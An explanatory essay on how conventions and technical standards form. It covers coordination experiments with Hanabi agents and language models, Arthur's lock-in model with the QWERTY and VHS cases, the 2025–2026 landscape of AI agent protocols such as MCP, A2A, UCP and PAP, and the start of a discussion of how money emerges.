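Hu and colleagues had also tried training based on level-k reasoning. It scored at most 2.48 in cross-play, and they remark that it was bound to fail in the lever game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) returned to the idea, naming other-play as the previous record holder. A method can apparently fail in the lever game and still do well in Hanabi, where hints also have a literal meaning that separately trained agents can use. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*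 (2026), off-belief learning builds directly on this by first training agents to read a partner's actions only for their literal content.

A weakness of cross-play tests is that the agents usually come from one team's code, whereas independent companies would write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents with 22 variants of the code in Yokai, a newer test environment. They discarded the 11 variants whose agents played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents from separate runs of the same variant averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. The small difference is encouraging for other-play, although one team chose all the variants and tested only one environment.

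Other recent work deals with partners that don't use the same method. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 challenge that tests agents with simulated human players built from records of games on a public Hanabi website. *ConventionPlay* (2026) pairs every agent in a training population with every other and uses the scores to identify which conventions are compatible. An agent that adapts to its partner can use several conventions.

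### Language models that disagree about what is natural

Language models share much more than separately trained Hanabi agents do, but this helps only if their training gave them the same habit for the choice at hand. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested a choice for which it had not. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (Either can also end the game for a small reward.)

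The light could mean "cat" or "dog". If every possible partner guesses, and a share p of them read the light Alice's way, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. Removing the wall always earns 5, so signalling is better only if p is above three quarters. Alice has no good reason to expect that a stranger is that likely to read the light her way.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, which worked when it played with a copy of itself. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided that "light on" naturally meant the dog. Gemini had written in its reasoning that nothing favoured either meaning, but it chose one to avoid having to remove the wall. When different models played together, they scored well below 5 on average.

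The same model did not always behave consistently. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases when it expected an unfamiliar partner. When the prompt described the partner as an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases. In the rest, it turned the light on whatever the animal was, so Bob learned nothing from the light. More reasoning again had mixed effects, making Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often but making some smaller models imagine a shared convention more often. Translating the game into German also changed what some models did, which matters for agents that use the same website in different languages.

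Agents from different companies can thus share a convention for one task and have rival conventions for another before they interact, whereas the collective bias in the naming games arose through interaction. Further training could make rival conventions more common. Hayler and colleagues point out that developers may optimise a model to work well with copies of itself, which is how the Hanabi agents developed their private hints.

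Their own remedy is to give all agents a short text of general coordination principles. With it, the agents consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. Like other-play, this remedy requires developers to agree on something beforehand, but they don't have to foresee every task. In this game, only Alice needs the text, because Bob needs no convention once the wall is gone. If only Bob has it and Alice signals with the light, Bob's cautious choice is to end the game for half a point.

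## When does one technical standard win, and when do several survive?

A company choosing a protocol for its agents can usually see which protocols other companies already use, unlike two strangers who have to guess how the other will read a light. A more widely used protocol lets the company's agents deal with more of the others.

In *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, Gandal (2002) defines a network effect as a benefit to consumers that grows with the total number who buy compatible products. The effect is direct in a telephone network, where every new subscriber is one more person to call. It is indirect when more users lead to a larger supply of something they all want, such as films for a video recorder.

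### Liking against numbers

Suppose a firm can choose between protocols A and B. Its benefit from each has two parts: how much it likes the protocol for its own reasons (a or b), and a gain v for every other firm that uses the same one:

$$U_A = a + v\,n_A, \qquad U_B = b + v\,n_B$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of other users. A firm that likes B better will still do better with A if

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{v}$$

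If an agent values standard B 5 more than standard A and gains 2 from each fellow user, it will choose A only when A leads by more than 2.5 users, which means at least three.

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model of a whole market on this comparison, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each sees how many have chosen A and B so far, picks the better option and keeps it for good. Half of them are of type R, which likes A better, and half are of type S, which likes B better. With the numbers above, their benefits could be:

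| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type R** | 10 + 2 per earlier adopter of A | 5 + 2 per earlier adopter of B |
| **Type S** | 5 + 2 per earlier adopter of A | 10 + 2 per earlier adopter of B |

Suppose the first five firms are R, S, R, R and R. Each takes its favourite, so A has four users and B has one. If the sixth firm is of type S, it gets 13 from A and 12 from B, so it takes A. A is now locked in, because its lead has grown and every later firm will take it too, whatever its type.

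Until one protocol leads by three, each adoption raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal chance. One protocol is certain to reach a lead of three eventually, which takes nine adoptions on average. If A leads by x, its chance of winning is (x + 3)/6, which is one half at the start, two thirds after the first firm chooses A, and five sixths if the next firm does too.

A larger market does not make the winner easier to predict. In Arthur's model, the first few adopters determine the winner before the rest arrive, whereas in the naming games with language models, the effects of chance in large groups averaged out over thousands of early meetings.

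Luck matters more when network effects are strong. Suppose 60 per cent of firms are of type R. The formula for unequal types, in the online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, then gives these chances that the majority's favourite wins:

| Lead needed for lock-in | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 98% |

If firms care a lot about matching others, a small lead is enough for a standard to win, and the winner is often the one that only a minority prefers. The contest lasts longer when firms care less about matching, which gives the majority's preference time to affect the outcome.

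### Locked in to the worse option

The winning standard can also be worse for everybody. Suppose all firms are alike, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 9 plus 3 for each. The first firm chooses A because 10 is more than 9. The hundredth firm also chooses A, because A is now worth 109 and B, which has no adopters, is still worth 9. If the other 99 firms had chosen B, the hundredth would get 306 from it. No firm made a mistake given what it could see. A subsidy for B of slightly more than 1 would have changed the first firm's choice, but changing the hundredth's would take more than 100.

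Expectations can speed up lock-in. Firms that expect A to win may choose it before it has any lead, and their choices then help it win. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) credits Katz and Shapiro, who published *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), with a formal analysis that supports this idea. A large company's announcement could speed up lock-in by making one protocol a focal point.

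Arthur's adopters never reconsider their choice, but Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied markets in which a new standard appears when many people already use an old one. If the change has to be gradual, the first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a market may keep the old standard even when the new one would be better overall. They call this "excess inertia". Network effects can also favour the new standard and produce "excess momentum", in which a market switches too readily because those who switch ignore the users they leave stranded.

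### What lets both survive

Arthur's result depends on a gain that keeps growing with every adopter. A buyer who needs ten suppliers gets little from the ten-thousandth, so the gain may level off. Suppose it stops growing after three users, which caps it at 6. Then A is worth at most 11 to an S firm, while B is worth 12 once it has one user. Lock-in happens only if the first three firms are all of the same type, which is one case in four. Otherwise, both protocols keep attracting the firms that prefer them. With a cap of 4, lock-in can't happen.

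The gain may also come only from the users a firm deals with. A railway benefits from a track gauge when the railways it connects to use the same one, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out, and gauges on another continent make no difference. Two industries that never trade with each other are like two separate runs of Arthur's model, so if each of two protocols is equally likely to win, the industries will end up with different ones half the time. If they trade a little, both protocols can survive if firms in each industry do enough of their business with each other to meet Morris's condition.

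Strong differences in need delay lock-in. If each type's preference in the example were twenty times as strong, lock-in would require a lead of about 50, which takes about 2,500 adoptions on average. A market of 500 firms would usually run out of adopters first. Arthur gives the example of two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but could spin only a narrow range of cotton grades. Manufacturers had access to different cotton, so many had good reason to keep the mule no matter how many others bought rings.

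### The QWERTY dispute

David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon offered designs that avoided this jamming, some with a keyboard that David considers more sensible. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY.

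David's explanation is that the choices of typists and offices depended on each other. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s and developed on Remington's keyboard. Typists had reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and offices had reason to buy the layout that most typists knew. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because changing a machine's keys cost less than retraining a typist.

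He also argues that the industry standardised on the wrong system. His main evidence is a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Retraining typists on it supposedly paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They retold their case in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In a Navy study, 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard and 18 others received further training on QWERTY. Speeds rose by 75 per cent in the Dvorak group and 28 per cent in the QWERTY group, but the study measured the two gains differently. It compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hides any progress made within each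 set of four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who stood to profit from the keyboard's patent, apparently ran the study himself.

A later test for the US government's General Services Administration favored QWERTY. Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who trained on QWERTY.

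Strong's result is good evidence that an office should not retrain its typists, though it comes from only twenty people. It is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. David could accept that retraining is expensive, since this is part of his explanation of why QWERTY lasted. But he also needs good evidence that the world would type much faster if it had chosen a different layout, and he no longer has it.

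Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and argue that QWERTY was close to the best layout for the machine it was designed for. Neighbouring typebars tended to jam, so Sholes put letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring typebars. In the about 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other only 146 times. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, this would have happened 2,358 times.

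This advantage shrank when the mechanism changed, so it can't explain why people still use QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay suggest that QWERTY happens to alternate well between the hands and that no rival offers enough of an improvement to justify switching. They also point out that computer users can switch layouts in software, and hardly any do. This is weak evidence against lock-in, because users who switch still face weeks of relearning. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of an inferior product persisting. This is weak evidence for a similar reason, because the participants did not have years of typing practice to lose.

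### VHS and Betamax

An early lead does not guarantee that a standard will win. Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) introduced the incompatible VHS, but Betamax fell behind VHS in 1978. By the end of the 1980s, Sony and its partners had stopped making Beta models (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, 1992).

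Recording time seems to have been the most important early difference. The first Betamax could record for 60 minutes, JVC's VHS machine for 120, and RCA's for 240, according to The National Interest's *Betamax vs. VHS*. Buyers who wanted to tape a whole film therefore had a reason to choose VHS even if nobody else owned one. More hardware companies also supported VHS, which kept its price down. Network effects then added to its lead, because video shops stocked far more films for VHS than for Betamax. In terms of the model, Betamax's head start was too small to outweigh buyers' preference for VHS, and once VHS was ahead, its larger selection of films gave even people who preferred Betamax a reason to avoid it.

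Whether the worse product won depends on what buyers want from a video recorder. The appendix on Arthur's model calls VHS an inferior technology, while Liebowitz and Margolis reply that many buyers thought it was better, and that it did offer longer recording time. JVC set the standard but, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, earned little on its investment because it had shared the technology so openly.

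### Rivals that last

Keyboard layouts also show a lasting split, with Germany using QWERTZ and France using AZERTY. Galbraith and Kay report that the Adler typewriter had a QWERTY keyboard in France in 1901 and an AZERTY one by 1911, though nobody has found a record of why. A typist in Lyon benefits from French machines and typing schools but hardly at all from those in Leipzig, so the network effect stops roughly at the border.

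The split also causes very little trouble, because a letter typed on a French keyboard looks the same as one typed on a German keyboard. The layout only has to suit the typist and the machine. Companies could likewise keep different formats for their agents' internal work, as long as the agents use a common format with outsiders.

Game consoles also stayed incompatible, though this caused their users more trouble. Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft sold rival consoles for more than twenty years after Microsoft entered the market in 2001. Players want different games, and someone who plays with three friends needs the console those friends have, even if another is more popular worldwide. Companies that have fallen behind also get another chance every few years, when a new generation of consoles comes out. Many studios publish the same game for several consoles, so owners of a less popular one still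 have plenty to play.

### Converters and the use of several standards

Economists call the studios' use of several standards at once multi-homing. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, group it with converters as one of four ways to make products compatible. The other three are letting users choose independently, negotiating in a standards organisation, and following a leader.

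A converter weakens the pull towards one standard because it gives users part of the benefit of the other network. Let c be the share of the normal gain that remains after conversion. Then

$$U_A = a + v(n_A + c\,n_B), \qquad U_B = b + v(n_B + c\,n_A)$$

and a firm that likes B better will choose A only if

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{v(1-c)}$$

With the earlier numbers and a converter that preserves 90 per cent of the gain, the lead has to exceed 25 instead of 2.5. Reaching that lead takes more than 600 adoptions on average instead of nine. With a perfect converter, no lead is large enough.

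This can leave firms worse off than they would be with a single standard. Suppose 60 firms like A better and use it, and 40 like B better and use that. Without a converter, a B firm gets 88 and would get 125 by switching, so the split will not last. With the converter, it gets 196 and would get slightly less, 195.2, if it switched alone. It stays with B, and so do the others. But if all hundred firms used A, the firms that prefer B would get 203 each, and the firms that prefer A would get 208 instead of 200. The converter makes the split comfortable enough that nobody leaves it. (It is still far better than the same split without one.)

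Multi-homing, or running both standards, can preserve a split or end it. In the same market without a converter, a B firm gains 37 by switching to A. If it adds A and keeps B, it gains 120 minus the cost of running both, so adding A is better than switching if that cost is below 83. Once all forty B firms have added A, every firm can deal with every other through A. Each B firm will then keep B only if the upkeep costs less than 5, the amount by which it prefers B. Running both for a while also protects early movers from the isolation that causes the excess inertia Farrell and Saloner describe.

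### Does cheap code change this for AI agents?

Agents that run on language models can read a protocol's documentation, write the code to use it, and translate messages between formats, so lock-in will arguably matter less for them than it did for typists. A company that picked the losing protocol can have its agents write a connector to the winning one. A better new protocol can spread before thousands of programmers have learned it, and an agent can support both the old and new protocols during the change. On this view, a standard that won by early accident should be easier to replace. The market need not converge, though, because easy translation also makes it easier to keep using different protocols.

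The counterargument is that programming is only part of the work of adding a protocol. Suppose a company needs 80 hours for the programming and another 80 for the security review and contracts. If agents cut the programming to one hour, the total is still 81 hours. Agents could also help with the review, but a company liable for their mistakes may still want its own staff to approve a new connection. A contract that names a format can't change without the other party's consent, and a supplier's old ordering system stays in place until the supplier replaces it.

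The cost of reviewing translators also gives companies a reason to prefer a common protocol, even when translators cost nothing to write. An attacker could use any translator to alter an order, or a translator could turn "03/04" into the wrong date without anyone noticing. Ten protocols need 45 two-way translators if each pair has its own, but only nine if everyone translates to and from one of the ten.

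Both arguments are inferred from older technologies, and which is closer to the truth probably depends on the task. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in the layout of a product catalogue, translation may work well enough for many formats to survive. The pressure to settle on a few standards should be stronger for payments and access rights, where each new connection needs careful checking.

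Typewriter makers adapted their keyboards to typists because changing the keys cost less than retraining the typists. If agents' code becomes the cheapest thing to change, companies may adapt it to whatever is hardest to change, such as a bank's payment system or a supplier's twenty-year-old database. Cheap code changes could then weaken lock-in among new agent protocols while keeping the old standards underneath them in use for longer.

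## Are the protocols that connect AI agents converging?

Most of the industry now uses one protocol to connect agents to tools, and one protocol has a large lead in connecting agents to each other. Several overlapping protocols for shopping, permission and payment were still in use or under development in late 2026, and many companies support more than one.

Engineers sort protocols into layers. Each layer does one job, and a company can change the protocol in one layer without changing the others.

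| Layer | What the two sides must settle | Main protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | how a program lists what it can do, how an agent calls it, and what comes back | Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Agent to agent | how agents find each other, describe their skills, and exchange tasks and results | Agent2Agent (A2A), Agent Network Protocol (ANP) |
| Shopping | how to describe products, baskets and orders | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) |
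| Permission | which agent is asking, whom it acts for, and what it may do on that person's account | Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), Personal Agent Protocol (PAP), Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) |
| Payment | who approved the purchase, and how the seller asks for and receives the money | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), x402, Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) |

### One order of salmon

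Saboo and Overholt (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, show how the layers fit together. They work for Google, and their example is an agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant:

1. The agent checks the restaurant's stock database through MCP. Only three pounds of salmon are left.
2. It asks another company's agent for today's wholesale price. That agent has published an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills and says where to send messages. A2A defines the card and the messages.
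3. It orders ten pounds of salmon and three bottles of olive oil. UCP fixes the form of the order, so the agent can send the same kind of request to any supplier that uses UCP.
4. It attaches proof that someone approved the purchase. Under AP2, the restaurant's owner first issues a mandate that names the allowed suppliers and expires after an hour. The agent then creates a second mandate for this basket and its price of $294, which a manager signs. A receipt completes the record.

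The example leaves out the permission layer. If the restaurant had an account with the supplier, the supplier would also need to know whether the agent may use it, and whether the agent may change old orders or only view them. The restaurant pays by card, so the card network moves the money, not AP2. For a two-cent price report, the card fee would probably exceed the price, and x402 or MPP might suit the purchase better.

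### Tools: one protocol

Anthropic released MCP, a shared protocol for connecting AI applications to tools, on 25 November 2024. Without one, connecting ten applications to a hundred tools can take a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs a single connector, or 110 in all. Anthropic's main rivals announced support for MCP instead of insisting on protocols of their own, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google in April.

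In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts software that competitors develop together. A company that adopts a rival's protocol risks the rival later changing it to suit its own products. Neutral ownership reduces that risk, so companies can more easily settle on a protocol that someone else designed.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations on 22 October, up from 247 in August (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge*, 2026). The foundation started with three projects and now has ten (Goodtech, *Agentic AI Foundation*). The latest four came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. OpenAI's project is a common format for requests to language models, which should let developers change models without rewriting their code.

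Membership is a poor measure of use, because a bank can join just to follow the discussions and a company can use MCP without joining. Stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, are no better, since a star is little more than a bookmark. Downloads are a better measure, but they overstate use. When Anthropic donated MCP, it counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with the protocol, but an automated test that reinstalls a kit every night adds about thirty downloads a month without adding a user.

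Support from competing products is stronger evidence. A company can build one MCP server, the program that offers its tools to agents, and agents running on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can all use it. The effective number of protocols for connecting agents to tools is therefore probably close to 1. MCP's main competition may be using no special protocol, because an agent that writes code can read a service's documentation and call its ordinary programming interface directly.

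### Agent to agent: an early merger

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM had introduced its Agent Communication Protocol only a month before A2A appeared. In August 2025 the IBM team agreed to stop developing it separately and to bring its work into A2A. (IBM's protocol was also known as ACP. Below, ACP always means the shopping protocol.)

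The timing helped because IBM's protocol still had few users after five months, and Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia comes from people who already use the old standard.

ANP, which Gaowei Chang started in 2024 as an open-source project, remains separate. It goes further than A2A by giving agents identifiers that they can prove are theirs without relying on one central company, and by letting two agents negotiate which protocol to use for the rest of their conversation. It does much of the same work as A2A but has attracted far fewer large companies.

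A2A clearly leads in backing, but its lead in use is harder to judge. Partner lists don't show how often agents from different companies exchange A2A messages. Within a company, developers can use MCP to make one agent available to another as a tool, so they may not need A2A. If an agent deals mostly with others in its own company, Morris's condition implies that the company can keep its own arrangement whatever the rest of the industry does.

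### Shopping: two protocols and a go-between

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, released ACP on 29 September 2025. On 11 January 2026, Shopify (2026), whose software runs online shops, announced UCP, which it had developed with Google. The two protocols largely overlap. Both cover checkout and payment, but UCP also covers finding products and what happens after the sale, according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (poppy.md, 2026), from an unofficial website that tracks PAP.

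Agents in this market deal with shops, so the useful success rate is the share of agent–shop meetings in which the two have a protocol in common. If half of the agents use only UCP and half only ACP, and the shops are divided in the same way, half of the meetings succeed. If 80 per cent of the shops then rent their software from one platform that switches on both protocols, every meeting with those shops succeeds, as do half of the meetings with the rest. The overall rate rises to 90 per cent, although the agents are still evenly split and neither protocol is any closer to becoming the standard.

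Shopify acts as something like a converter for its merchants, who can sell through Google's AI products, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT and manage all of these from one control panel. As in the market with 60 firms on one standard and 40 on the other, a converter can reduce the inconvenience of a split enough for it to last.

Agents can also get around the split between protocols by using websites built for people. This often lets them complete a purchase at a shop that supports no agent protocol. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can fill in forms on almost any site as a person would, and can also exchange structured data with shops through Shopify and Stripe. PPC Land quotes an observer, Kaziukėnas, who calls browsing slow and fragile and expects most websites to block agents that do it. If they do, shops that want to sell to agents will have to support at least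 one protocol.

The number of sites that use UCP would be a poor guide to how many shop owners had chosen it, because a platform could switch the protocol on for a hundred thousand shops with a single decision.

### Permission: rivals that soon joined forces

Many companies can only block personal agents or let them sign in with the user's password and do anything the user could do. The Personal Agent Protocol (PAP, nicknamed Poppy) lets companies grant more limited access. In an example on the protocol's website, any agent may search a hotel's rooms, but it can see a guest's reservations only after the guest signs in, and can book a room only with the guest's approval. The hotel publishes a file that tells agents how to connect. The guest signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses what the agent may do, using OAuth, an older standard that many websites use for sign-in.

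Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced PAP with Meta on 6 October 2026. That day, Decagon and Instinct launched PACT to solve the same problem, although Instinct was also a PAP partner. By 11 October, poppy.md described PACT as an input to PAP's working group, "at least on paper". PACT seems to have joined its rival in less than a week, compared with five months for IBM's protocol.

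TAP, which Visa and the internet company Cloudflare launched in October 2025, is harder to classify. It lets a shop verify which agent is sending a request, while PAP lets the shop see which customer sent the agent and what the agent may do. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, calls TAP a rival but notes that Stripe and Shopify had joined both. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, shows that PAP had more than 100 design partners by November and that Visa's logo was among those listed. "Rival" may be too strong, though a logo on a list doesn't show that Visa has built anything with PAP.

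Dina also reports that Visa's link with ChatGPT lets agents buy from about 175 million merchants under TAP. That is probably the number of merchants that accept Visa, not the number that check agents' signatures.

PAP reached version 1.0 in mid-November. According to Sierra's announcement, every Shopify store now publishes a PAP file automatically, and Muse looks for one on each site it visits. Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November. All four files followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 could use none of them. Counting published files can therefore overstate how many sites and agents are able to work together. This split is probably temporary, because Shopify can update all its stores at once and an agent can support both versions in the meantime.

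The announcement's list of companies using PAP also includes some that were still developing or exploring their services. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, but was still working on letting customers complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Synchrony, a consumer lender, was only exploring what it might offer.

Agents and shops can share a protocol and still misunderstand each other. The example for PAP's first draft had two permissions, read and write. In the example for version 1.0, a company defines its own, such as "orders:write", which lets an agent exchange or return items and change bookings. Another shop could use the same name for a permission that also covers cancelling a subscription. The new version reduces this risk by having companies describe each permission in plain words and label the changes it allows, for instance as irreversible. But the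 agent or its user still has to read the description. The salmon order has a similar gap, because the owner's mandate has a standard format but describes the goods in ordinary English, so the meaning of "10 lbs salmon" depends on who reads it.

### Payment: proof of approval and the transfer itself

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and it was still at version 0.1 when Saboo and Overholt described it six months later. AP2 plugs into UCP and records who approved a purchase. Since x402 and MPP deal with how the seller requests and receives the money, a company could use AP2 with either.

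Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 in May 2025. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and which websites hardly ever used. A purchase takes two requests:

1. The agent asks for something, such as a price report. The seller's server answers with code 402, the price, the accepted currency (usually a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) and where to send the payment.
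2. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server checks the payment and delivers the report.

A foundation for x402 began work in July 2026. Stripe and the payments company Tempo had already released a competing protocol, MPP, in March. MPP uses the same status code as x402 but different messages. It can also handle card payments, and it lets an agent approve a total once and then spend it in many small amounts.

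MPP's documentation describes it as backwards-compatible with x402, so an agent built for MPP should be able to pay a seller that uses x402. The reverse does not follow:

| | Seller uses x402 | Seller uses only MPP |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses only x402** | works | fails |
| **Agent uses MPP** | works | works |

The agent and the seller also need a payment method in common. With this one-way converter, an agent can reach more sellers by using MPP, while a seller can reach more agents by using x402. Even if every agent moved to MPP, that would give sellers no reason to follow, so both protocols might last. A seller might still switch for other reasons, such as to accept cards.

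Public counts of x402 payments don't show which protocol is ahead, because they may include test traffic. A developer who sends a thousand one-cent payments between two of their own programs adds a thousand payments to the count, even though no trade took place. The value of payments between unrelated parties would be a better measure, but it is harder to obtain.

### Do the protocols compete?

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) treats the growing number of agent protocols as a problem. Saboo and Overholt reply to this kind of worry that the protocols in their guide each solve a different problem and work together in one agent. Their salmon order example supports this, since the agent needs one way to read the stock and another to place the order, and neither can replace the other. UCP messages can also travel over MCP or A2A.

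But the guide covers only one protocol for each job. Google started three of them, A2A, UCP and AP2, and the guide omits ACP, the shopping protocol that OpenAI and Stripe released. One test of whether two protocols are complements or competitors is whether a company would still need the second if everyone it dealt with used the first. A shop would still need UCP if every agent used MCP, but it would have much less use for ACP if every agent used UCP.

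By this test, MCP and UCP are complements, while UCP and ACP compete in most of what they do. TAP and PAP fall in between. poppy.md rates their overlap as high in purpose but low in mechanism, and predicts that some businesses will check both. PACT and PAP competed directly until PACT's backers joined the group behind PAP.

Protocols that do different jobs can also start to overlap. PAP's developers left payments out of version 1.0 but plan to add them, which could bring PAP into competition with ACP and perhaps AP2. A2A, UCP and PAP already overlap slightly, because each has companies publish a file at a fixed address describing what they offer. A supplier that supports all three has to publish three files and keep them consistent. This is only a modest amount of extra work, so this overlap alone probably won't force the protocols to merge.

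Companies have commercial reasons to compete even over an open protocol. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that the money tends to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the customer's session. Most customers will accept the recommended permissions, so in Neely's view the default in effect becomes the standard. This is a consultant's opinion, but it would explain why a company might join several groups, since it would not want to be absent from the one that sets the defaults.

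Competitors seem to want some common rules. On 22 November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that AI rivals were working together on protocols because agents need to communicate with each other. The protocols already have much in common. PAP relies on OAuth, x402 and MPP use the same web status code, and nearly all of these protocols send their messages over the ordinary web. This fits the idea that code that is easier to write will loosen lock-in among new protocols more than in the older standards they build on.

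### Who is choosing?

Companies choose most of these protocols, and a few large companies choose on behalf of many shops or users. In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time, and the chance order of their arrival decides which option wins. But when Shopify adds a file to every store, or Meta makes Muse look for PAP files first, one decision covers a very large number of shops or users. The outcome then depends less on chance and more on the interests of a few large companies. These companies needn't settle on the same protocol, and some support several. Shopify backs UCP, PAP and TAP, and Stripe has helped to develop two of the protocols and joined others.

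*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, a system that lets agents make more of the choices themselves. Two agents start by writing to each other in ordinary language. If they often exchange the same kind of message, they negotiate a format and record it in a document. Each then has its language model write a short program that handles the format, so later messages no longer need the model. If the program fails, the agents can go back to ordinary language.

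In a demonstration with 100 agents, using Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language for everything, because the agents used the language models less often. The agents could also share their format documents, which lets a format spread beyond the pair that invented it. But Agora doesn't require the whole population to use one format for a task. Different groups could keep different formats and still communicate, because agents can learn a new format easily and fall back on ordinary language.

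Coding agents have a less visible influence, because they choose languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code) whenever the user doesn't name any. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models in *LLMs Love Python*. Even when starting projects that Python suited poorly, the models used it in 58 per cent of cases and never used Rust, a faster language. They made similar choices without coordinating, probably because they had learned similar habits from similar code, much as separate copies of a model pick the same answer in Schelling's games.

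Such habits could reinforce themselves. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* that language models succeed more often when they write code in popular languages and frameworks. This gives developers another reason to choose the popular option, and the resulting code may end up in the training data of later models. This is a new source of the feedback Arthur described, and it would favour whatever was popular when the models were trained. A new protocol would start at a disadvantage unless the agent looked up its documentation.

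The habits extend to commercial products. For its report *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026), the research company Amplifying gave Anthropic's Claude Code tasks such as adding payments to an application, without naming any product. When the agent had to choose a payment service, it picked Stripe about nine times in ten. For many other tasks, it often wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product, which pushes towards more variety. The tasks did not include a choice between agent protocols. But if a shop owner asks a coding agent to make a website ready for AI shoppers without saying how, the agent may be left to choose between UCP and ACP.

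## Would AI agents settle on one currency?

Agents that share a payment protocol can still pay in different currencies. Agents that pay for things today mostly use dollars or digital tokens worth a dollar, because people set up their payment systems that way. When researchers let language-model agents trade without a ready-made currency, the agents did not create one. If agents could choose more freely, the outcome would depend on what makes anyone accept a currency.

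### How a good becomes money

The Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), asked why people trade useful goods for metal disks that seem useless. His answer begins with barter, where goods differ in what he called saleableness, or how easily an owner can sell them at any time without accepting a poor price. Grain is very saleable, while someone who has to sell surgical instruments in a hurry may have to accept almost any price.

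The owner of the instruments therefore does well to swap them for something more saleable, even something they don't need, and then trade that for what they want. Menger thought the shrewdest traders did this first and others copied their success. As more people accept a good, it becomes still more saleable, until everyone accepts it. Nobody has to plan this or agree to it. Cattle, skins, cubes of tea, slabs of salt and cowrie shells served as money in various places, and different nations used different goods at the same time.

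Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, turned this idea into a model. Suppose an island has equal numbers of weavers, fishers and salters:

| | Make | Want |
|---|---|---|
| **Weavers** | cloth | salt |
| **Fishers** | fish | cloth |
| **Salters** | salt | fish |

People meet in random pairs, and each can store only one item. When two people from different trades meet with their own products, only one wants what the other has, so barter never works. Economists call this a lack of double coincidence of wants.

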